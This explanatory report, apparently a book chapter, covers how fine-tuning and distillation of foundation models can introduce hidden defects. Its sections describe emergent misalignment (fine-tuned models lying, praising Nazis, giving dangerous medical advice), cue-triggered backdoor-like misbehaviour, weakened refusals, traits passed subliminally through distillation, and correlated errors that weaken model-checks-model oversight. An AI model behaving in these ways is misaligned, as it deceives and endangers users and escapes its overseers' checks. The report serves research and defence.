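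The adaptation method limits what can change. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so a defect disappears only from answers to prompts that avoid or counteract it. A linear probe can give a bad feature no weight but can't add a missing one. LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the features, and in the label-noise experiments, adapted models inherited less damage when the method allowed more freedom to change the network. But fine-tuning can also create new defects or damage features that worked.

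Defects usually weaken when some of the new examples contradict them, or when the examples use many of the same weights. They can almost disappear when contradictory examples are common and training is long enough, as seems to have happened to the label noise in object detection. However, the evidence that defects disappear is weaker than the evidence that they persist, because tests may have missed the defect.

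A hospital can use these conditions to correct a defect it knows about. If the model ignores remarks about skipped medicine, for example, the hospital can add several hundred corrected summaries in which such remarks matter, train on them repeatedly, and test the model on differently worded notes from another ward. If the defect remains, the engineers can let the training change more of the weights or choose another foundation model.

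The hospital can't choose training examples that target a failure mode nobody has identified, so the outcome depends on what its records happen to contain. Suppose it takes the earlier model that describes injuries in milder words when the notes mention a complaint, and fine-tunes it on 40,000 old records, of which 400 (1%) mention a complaint. If the doctors described those 400 patients' injuries plainly, the training weakly counteracts the defect, like the one example in 100 that slowly reduced the weight of 5. If the doctors also chose milder words after a complaint, the same records train the model to keep doing so.

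## Can adaptation produce failures the foundation model did not show?

A hospital could test a foundation model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then fine-tune it into a summariser that misbehaves. Fine-tuning can bring out a tendency that the original model had but did not show, or weaken a safeguard its developer added. If another model wrote the training examples, fine-tuning can also pass on that model's traits. Researchers have produced all of these failures in experiments, sometimes with training data that looked harmless.

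### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant completing coding tasks with insecure code and not warning the user. On eight questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the fine-tuning examples.

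Neither of two control datasets made the model broadly misaligned in these tests. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and others suggested that insecure code implies a malicious assistant only when nobody has asked for it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the effect outside code, using wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not produce it. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. A hospital's old summaries contain some errors, but probably at a much lower rate.

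The strength of the effect depends on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, used LoRA to fine-tune eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets meant to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours, including deception and discrimination, before and after training, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They scored each change as

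(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 50% to 75% therefore scores 0.5, and the worst possible score is 1. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral's score may partly reflect lost ability, because its results on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 percentage points. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, LoRA changed the attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, so a different training method might have affected it more. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

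Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and those scores stayed near zero. This is reassuring for a hospital with sound training data. But the original eight questions were a poor guide to what had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions but raised the discrimination score to 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

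### Where the misbehaviour comes from

To find the cause of the misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", became more active in all the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. Those characters also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too.

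Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. These results suggest that the foundation model already contains much of what later goes wrong, even if it passes every behavioural test.

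Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil character. They ran 822 prompts through the original models and measured how far each prompt's activations lay from the average for the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. Models that were simply told to be evil did not show this pattern consistently. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the result.

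The disagreement affects whether engineers could detect misalignment by monitoring a single feature, which would work if that feature caused every case. Li and colleagues took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction in its activations associated with misalignment. The share of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed from the same model the direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the share rose to 15.3%. Wang and colleagues' feature did separate aligned from misaligned versions of GPT-4o across all their datasets, so monitoring one feature may work for some models, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it for a model where nobody has tested it.

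### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model with emergent misalignment on just 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such repairs can leave the misalignment in place for prompts that resemble the bad training data. They asked each model the usual questions, then asked them again with a cue from that data, such as an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

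| Training | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good chat examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The 10,000 good examples removed most of the problem. The last row is more surprising because it uses a control dataset that had seemed harmless in the original study. For GPT-4o, the same dataset had almost no effect even with the cue.

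The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. This works like a backdoor, although nobody planted a trigger for general misbehaviour. If one ward's old summaries were unusually bad, the hospital's model might misbehave only on notes in that ward's format.

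### Weaker refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and others showed that later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new examples are harmless. Researchers usually measure the effect by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive an unsafe answer.

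In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on school mathematics problems also made two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples did more damage. The mathematics problems contain no guidance on handling dangerous requests, but the model uses many of the same weights to process both. According to research summarised in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the effect on safety also depends on which harmless examples are used, so a model that stays safe after training on one dataset may become less safe after training on another.

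*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. If so, the model may keep most of what it learned in safety training but no longer act on it, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore.

Protecting refusals during fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. The method in *RefusalGuard* kept much more of the models' safety when they trained on mathematics. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful data, and the protected model scored 63.5% on the school mathematics test, compared with 72.5% for the model trained with ordinary LoRA.

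Weaker refusals are a different problem from emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model can also lose its refusals and still answer ordinary questions well. A hospital that uses a model only to summarise notes might not notice this loss, but it would matter if the hospital later used the same model to answer patients' questions.

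### A specialist model with new blind spots

Fine-tuning can also create errors in the task it is meant to improve. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compares Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built from Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's general chat version. The models had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers, were malicious. On 74 matched pairs of harmless and malicious scripts, Foundation-Sec classified 100% correctly and Llama 95.3%.

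Fetterman used activation patching to find the circuit behind these decisions. In Foundation-Sec, information about suspicious commands passes from an attention component in the first layer to a small group of attention components in layer 12. Replacing that group's activations reduced the average lead of "malicious" over "harmless" from 4.71 to 0.89 and changed the verdict on 87 of 293 pairs. Llama has the same basic circuit, but it is spread over more components. Security training therefore seems to have concentrated and specialised an existing circuit instead of building a new one.

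The specialised model had learned to rely on the usual form of certain commands. Fetterman rewrote malicious scripts without changing what they did, for example by using a command's standard abbreviation or changing its capitalisation.

| Kind of rewriting | Foundation-Sec misses | Llama misses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct changes, such as abbreviations | 6 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Commands assembled while the script runs | 4 of 46 | 0 of 46 |
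| Changes of capital letters | 9 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

Foundation-Sec had correctly classified the original of every rewritten script, so a test on those originals would have shown no errors. The misses were concentrated in a few techniques. One abbreviation, for example, caused a miss in all four scripts where Fetterman tried it. In these cases the layer-12 group still responded to the malicious content, but other parts of the network reversed its effect. Telling the model to judge a script by its overall purpose fixed the abbreviation problem, but it raised the number of misses from 5 to 12 on 43 of the scripts with changed capitals.

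These numbers are too small to estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Llama may also have caught the rewritten scripts partly because it calls more scripts malicious. Its extra errors on the matched pairs were mostly false alarms, and its average lead for "malicious" was about twice Foundation-Sec's. Both models were built from the same base model, but Foundation-Sec received its own instruction training after the security training, so either stage could have caused the difference.

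Fetterman proposes a way to find such weaknesses before anyone writes altered scripts. Engineers run ordinary malicious scripts through the base model and the adapted model and compare the two models' activations just after the layer-12 group. A simple probe, trained on the base model, estimates how strongly the circuit responds to each family of commands, and the families whose estimates differ most between the models have drifted most.

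The engineers then replaced the tokens of a suspicious command with a neutral average embedding to measure the change in each model's confidence. For a command that downloads files from the web, Llama's score for "malicious" fell by 1.60, as expected when evidence is removed, but Foundation-Sec's rose by 1.13. The command thus counted as evidence of malice in Llama but as evidence against it in Foundation-Sec. Foundation-Sec also misclassified this command every time it was abbreviated.

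The check helps engineers choose which families to test first, but a family that passes may still be unsafe. Only the download command showed this clear reversal, yet Foundation-Sec also missed rewritten versions of another command. The hospital could run the same check on drug names, though only on those its engineers thought to try. They could replace "penicillin" in the notes with a neutral embedding and compare how the probability of an allergy warning changes in the original and adapted models. If it rose in one model and fell in the other, the engineers should test abbreviations and brand names for that drug.

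### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and others found that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, can pass on traits that those outputs never mention. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then filtered the lists and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student named the teacher's favourite animal more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary model. They also found that misalignment could pass to a student in a similar way.

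van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models and added new traits. Their teachers wrote 30,000 lists each, and they kept 10,000 after removing any that contained anything but correctly formatted numbers. In one case, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named him as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Training on politicians' numbers also made Qwen less likely to refuse to name a favourite politician at all.

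The filter fails because there is no offending text for it to remove. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish lists by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. Given one list of each kind, it picked the right one only about 53% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. How the data carries the trait seems to vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies. In small Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, but in OLMo models only 5–36% did. In other models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so their order must have mattered.

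### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and others proved a theorem that helps explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher gets its trait from one small training step. If the student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights cannot move against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the training uses.

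The reason is clearest in the linear approximation. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights, and let *J* be a table showing how sensitive the outputs on the student's training inputs are to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. Reducing the squared error moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's change, one multiplies the two changes weight by weight and adds the results:

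Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The total is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative.

For example, in the earlier two-weight model, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the teacher and student both start with weights (1, 1), and training moves the teacher to (1.1, 1.2). The trait is the teacher's higher output for the input (0, 1), which rises from 1 to 1.2. The student trains only on a different input, (1, 1), for which the teacher gives 2.3 and the student gives 2. One step that subtracts a quarter of the gradient moves the student's weights to (1.15, 1.15). This raises its output for (0, 1) from 1 to 1.15, which is three quarters of the teacher's increase.

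A student that starts at (2, 0.5) outputs 2.5 for the training input, which is too high. The same kind of step moves it to (1.9, 0.4). Its output for (0, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which is further from the teacher's output, so imitating the same data has moved this student away from the trait.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, which can be zero. If the only training input were (1, 0), the first student's second weight would stay at 1 and the student would not acquire the trait. Real students also take many steps, and in most of these experiments the teacher's trait came from a system prompt, not from a training step. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction and that the student learns a similar shift. Traits that the researchers could not produce by adding such a shift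 directly, like a love of raccoons, did not pass to students.

### How far subliminal learning reaches

Later experiments confirm that traits pass from teacher to student much more readily when both are built from the same foundation model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few percent. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that even an ability can pass through unrelated text. A teacher trained to count letters in words answered general instructions, and a student built from the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A student built from a different model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

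But using a different foundation model does not fully protect the student. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted those that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the two models had different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfer between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' language ability.

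In another common form of distillation, the student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Here, a shared model gave no consistent advantage in Tang and colleagues' main comparison. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even though the researchers had screened the text for references to bears. The teacher's probabilities can reveal its preference even if the word "bear" never appears.

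Subliminal learning can also be fragile. van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no effect in Ministral 8B. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in Qwen the effect depended on the size of the added LoRA tables and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues have since produced it with full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. One group of student models named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A test without that prompt could therefore miss the trait.

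### Testing the adapted model

An adapted model can fail tests that its foundation model passed, so the hospital has to test the model it will use, and test it again whenever it retrains. Running the same tests on the foundation model helps show what fine-tuning changed. The tests should use the hospital's own system prompt and note formats, since some failures appear only with these. They should also include harmful requests, even if the summariser seldom receives any.

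Comparing activations might reveal a problem before the model's answers do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. But the researchers already knew which feature to watch, which the hospital would not know for a new kind of failure.

An adapted model can have defects that its training data doesn't show. Suppose the model that wrote the hospital's artificial examples describes injuries in milder words after a complaint, and the hospital removes every example that mentions a complaint. A model trained on the remaining summaries might still pick up the habit if both models came from the same foundation model. Nobody seems to have tested this for such a specific habit, but reading the remaining summaries would not show whether it could be passed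 on. The hospital should therefore record which model wrote any artificial examples and which foundation model it came from.

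## What happens when many products share one foundation model?

The hospital is probably not the only organisation that builds on the model it downloaded. Suppose the family doctor uses a program that looks for risks in incoming discharge summaries, and the pharmacy uses one that checks prescriptions against the patient's history. Each of the three systems fails on 5% of patients. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same patient is

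0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or 0.0125%, about one patient in 8,000. But if one defect in a shared foundation model causes all the failures, the systems fail on the same patients, and the figure is 5%, or one patient in 20.

Testing the products one at a time can't reveal this difference, because each fails on 5% of patients in both cases. A certified bound on each product's failure rate wouldn't reveal it either.

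| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| All three systems fail | 0.0125% of patients | 5% |
| At least one system fails | 14.3% | 5% |

Sharing a foundation model does the most damage when people rely on one system to catch another's mistakes. When any single failure is harmful, such as a leaked patient record, a shared defect affects fewer patients than separate defects would. Real products usually fall between the two columns, since some defects survive adaptation and others don't.

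### Using one model to check another

Developers often use a second language model to check the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the probability that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 5% and the errors are independent, both models accept 0.25% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure is

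0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%. The second model then misses about a third of the first one's errors instead of one in 20.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using a probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an adopter would do better to measure the specific pair than to assume that two brands make different mistakes.

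A tester can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check does not detect the error.

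A model can also be a biased judge of models like it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right (51% against 41%). A hospital that used such a judge to choose between two summarisers could pick the worse one.

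### How similar are different models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used 71 models from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing open models. On HELM, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where the questions had more options, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

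They then used regression to estimate what made agreement more likely. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not included |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Common origins mattered more than accuracy on Hugging Face, but accuracy mattered more on HELM. Many HELM models are commercial products whose makers don't disclose their architecture, so part of the apparent effect of accuracy could come from hidden common origins. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A shared architecture is also a broader category than a shared foundation model, because two developers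 can train separate models to the same design.

Newer studies find that models' errors are substantially correlated even across families, and only slightly more so within a family. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them on a mixture of tasks, and 0.40 and 0.38 on harder questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between same-family and cross-family correlations for rough numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated at 0.77 on average, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

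Accurate models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. The study of numerical estimates flagged possible key errors in 5.5% of its questions, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%, so mistaken keys were not the main cause of the shared errors there.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. For Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth

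9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. "Wrong" here means differing from the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed, so the error rates would probably be lower for clearer questions.

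Majority votes are also less accurate when weak models outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models gave the right answer to 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a user could not have known which one.

Measuring how often pairs of models fail together can miss how often all of them do. Suppose any two of the three systems in the opening example fail together on 0.25% of patients, as independence predicts. If those are the same patients for every pair, all three systems fail together on 0.25% of patients, 20 times as often as if they were fully independent. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted. Some of the models were very strong at mathematics, so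 faulty reference answers or grading may account for some of the 17.

### Monoculture or hard cases?

Researchers worried about shared algorithms before chat assistants became common. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm. They showed that sharing an algorithm could make employers' hiring decisions worse overall, even if it was more accurate than each employer's alternative. Others studied systemic exclusion, in which every employer or lender rejects the same person. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg replied that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more choice.

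Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and language models. Twenty employers each ranked the applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have got none. Some of these rejections are correct, since some applicants are unsuitable for the job.

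The same problem complicates the measurements of shared mistakes. Suppose 10% of patients have complicated records, each system fails on half of those patients, and no system fails on anyone else. Each system still has a failure rate of 5%. Even if the failures on complicated records are independent, all three systems fail together on

0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125

or 1.25% of patients, a hundred times more than the first calculation gave, although the systems have no defect in common.

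Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlations shrank to noise, then reappeared as they added other developers' models. On Hugging Face, models formed two clusters that seemed to follow their developers and families rather than the subjects they were good at, so some of the similarity there probably comes from common origins.

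The cause makes no difference to a patient whom all three systems fail, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing one system's foundation model could help if the cause is a shared defect, but a complicated record may need a doctor's attention whichever model processes it.

An adopter can look for a different second model by comparing outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared responses from 38 models using ordinary data compression. If two responses share patterns, a compressor can store them in less space together than separately. After correcting for length and character frequency, they chose groups of five models whose responses shared few patterns. Under majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't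 require access to the weights or labelled answers.

### Family trees of public models

People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name the model it was made from, so researchers can draw family trees. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 direct descendants, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantized, meaning they store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have descendants of their own.

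A few model families account for most new models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that the share of new adapted models built on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. This figure covers the leading language models on Hugging Face and counts models, not their users, so it doesn't mean that 69% of products use Qwen. Still, a defect in a popular Qwen model could reach many adapted models.

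Information about a model tends to get lost as people adapt it. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card, the document that describes a model and its uses, was on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of the adapted models had cards that mentioned automatic generation. Someone who adapts a model already fine-tuned twice may therefore learn little about the original.

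The trees also depend on what developers choose to declare. A model distilled from another's outputs might not appear as its descendant, even though distillation can pass on traits that are never mentioned in the training text. Laufer and colleagues found that related models in these trees resembled each other, but they compared descriptions such as licences, languages and tasks, not behaviour, so the resemblance doesn't show that the models share defects.

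### The layers between the model and the user

Two products built on the same model can behave differently because of the software layers around it, which include system prompts, filters, quantization, databases, and a user's stored preferences. Each layer can strengthen, weaken, or cancel the effect of another. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the combined effect a cascade.

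They illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that supports a company's employees. A user writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and working late, and another company's program classifies the case as a mental health crisis. An open-weight model then receives a crisis plan and writes a therapeutic reply, and the company files a formal report. The language model may have responded sensibly to the plan it received, so testing the model alone would not have shown that the system turns ordinary stress into a workplace case.

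The hospital could have a similar problem. Suppose a privacy filter replaces the nurses' names with "[removed]", and a search tool passes on only paragraphs with a named author. The filter works as intended, and so does the search tool when its engineers test it on unfiltered notes. Together they remove every nursing note before it reaches the model, including the remark about the blood thinner. The summary then omits the remark, and the hospital could easily blame the foundation model.

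Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should examine how components interact, as well as test the model and the finished product. Testing the whole product could reveal that nursing notes are missing, but engineers would need a record of what passed between the layers to find out why. They argue from examples and do not measure how often such interactions cause harm. Testing every combination would also be impossible, since ten optional components already allow 1,024 (2¹⁰) configurations.

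### Who can find and repair a defect?

In such a chain, each organisation usually sees and controls only its own part. The maker knows how it trained the model but doesn't see the hospital's notes, prompts or corrected summaries. The hospital sees the mistakes but often can't find out what in the training caused them. If a supplier adapted the model before the hospital bought it, the hospital may not know which foundation model it has.

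Suppose the hospital traces an omission to the foundation model and tells the maker, who releases a corrected version. The release doesn't change the hospital's fine-tuned copy or the copies at the family doctor's practice and the pharmacy. The maker of an open-weight model can't easily warn everyone affected, because a company can download the model once and make any number of internal copies.

Transferring the hospital's adaptation to the corrected model may not be simple either. In the earlier two-weight example, the maker's weights were (1, 5) and the correct weights for the task were (3, 0). Fine-tuning changed the hospital's copy to (3, 5), so the adaptation added (2, 0). If the maker corrects only the defect and releases (1, 0), adding the same adaptation gives

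(1, 0) + (2, 0) = (3, 0)

which is right. But if the maker's retraining also moves the first weight to 2, the result is (4, 0), and the system now makes mistakes on cases it used to handle correctly. Putting the hospital's old LoRA tables on a new foundation model carries the same risk. The hospital would have to test the combination and might have to repeat the fine-tuning.

Repairs are faster when the maker runs the model on its own computers and customers send it requests, because the maker can replace the model for everyone at once. The replacement can also change a product that an adopter has already tested, so the adopter needs notice and time to repeat the tests.

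### What EU law requires makers to pass on

The EU's AI Act sets rules for makers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large foundation models. Under Article 53, they must give organisations that build systems on these models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system that can use it, and its acceptable-use policy
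- its release date, licence, architecture and number of weights
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to build it into a system
- where applicable, the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the maker selected and prepared the data

The maker must keep this information up to date. The minimum list doesn't include safety test results, known defects, or warnings to existing adopters when the maker discovers a new defect. The general duty to explain the model's limitations could still cover a serious defect that the maker knows about.

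Makers don't have to provide this documentation for models under a free and open-source licence if they publish the weights, the architecture and information about use. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model freely, so publishing the weights isn't enough. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Makers of exempt models still have to publish a summary of the training content, but the hospital could have complete access to the weights and very little explanation of them.

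These duties began on 2 August 2025, though makers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Organisations that build on a model can also complain to the Commission if they think the maker's documentation is inadequate, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article on the start of enforcement.

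The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears to have left these documentation duties in place. The main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited uses, wider permission to process personal data when looking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone now oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The hospital built its system on another organisation's model, so national authorities would normally supervise the system, while the AI Office supervises the model's maker.

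### The case for sharing a model

A shared model also attracts more scrutiny. Suppose a defect appears in one summary out of 50,000, and each of 100 hospitals can afford to check 1,000 summaries. A hospital that tests its own model alone has about a 2% chance of seeing the defect. If all the hospitals use the same model and pool their results, they check 100,000 summaries, and the chance that at least one shows the defect is

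1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.86

or 86%. With 100 unrelated models, each hospital would have to find its own defects. Outside researchers also have more reason to study a model that many people use, and as Neumann and Singh acknowledge, open weights help auditors examine it. One published list of a model's under-trained tokens can help everyone who adopts that model.

This is a good argument for sharing a well-maintained model, but it holds only if the checkers recognise the defect when they see it. If all 100 hospitals use a form that covers only drugs and allergies, their 100,000 checks won't reveal that the model describes injuries more mildly after a complaint. Sharing a model also helps attackers, since a prompt that defeats one product may work on the others.

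Pooling results also requires hospitals to know which ones apply to them. Each hospital would have to record the exact version of the foundation model, any adapted version in between, and its own changes. It would also have to report defects somewhere the others would look. Otherwise, a hospital could read another's warning about a model without realising that its own supplier had started from the same model.
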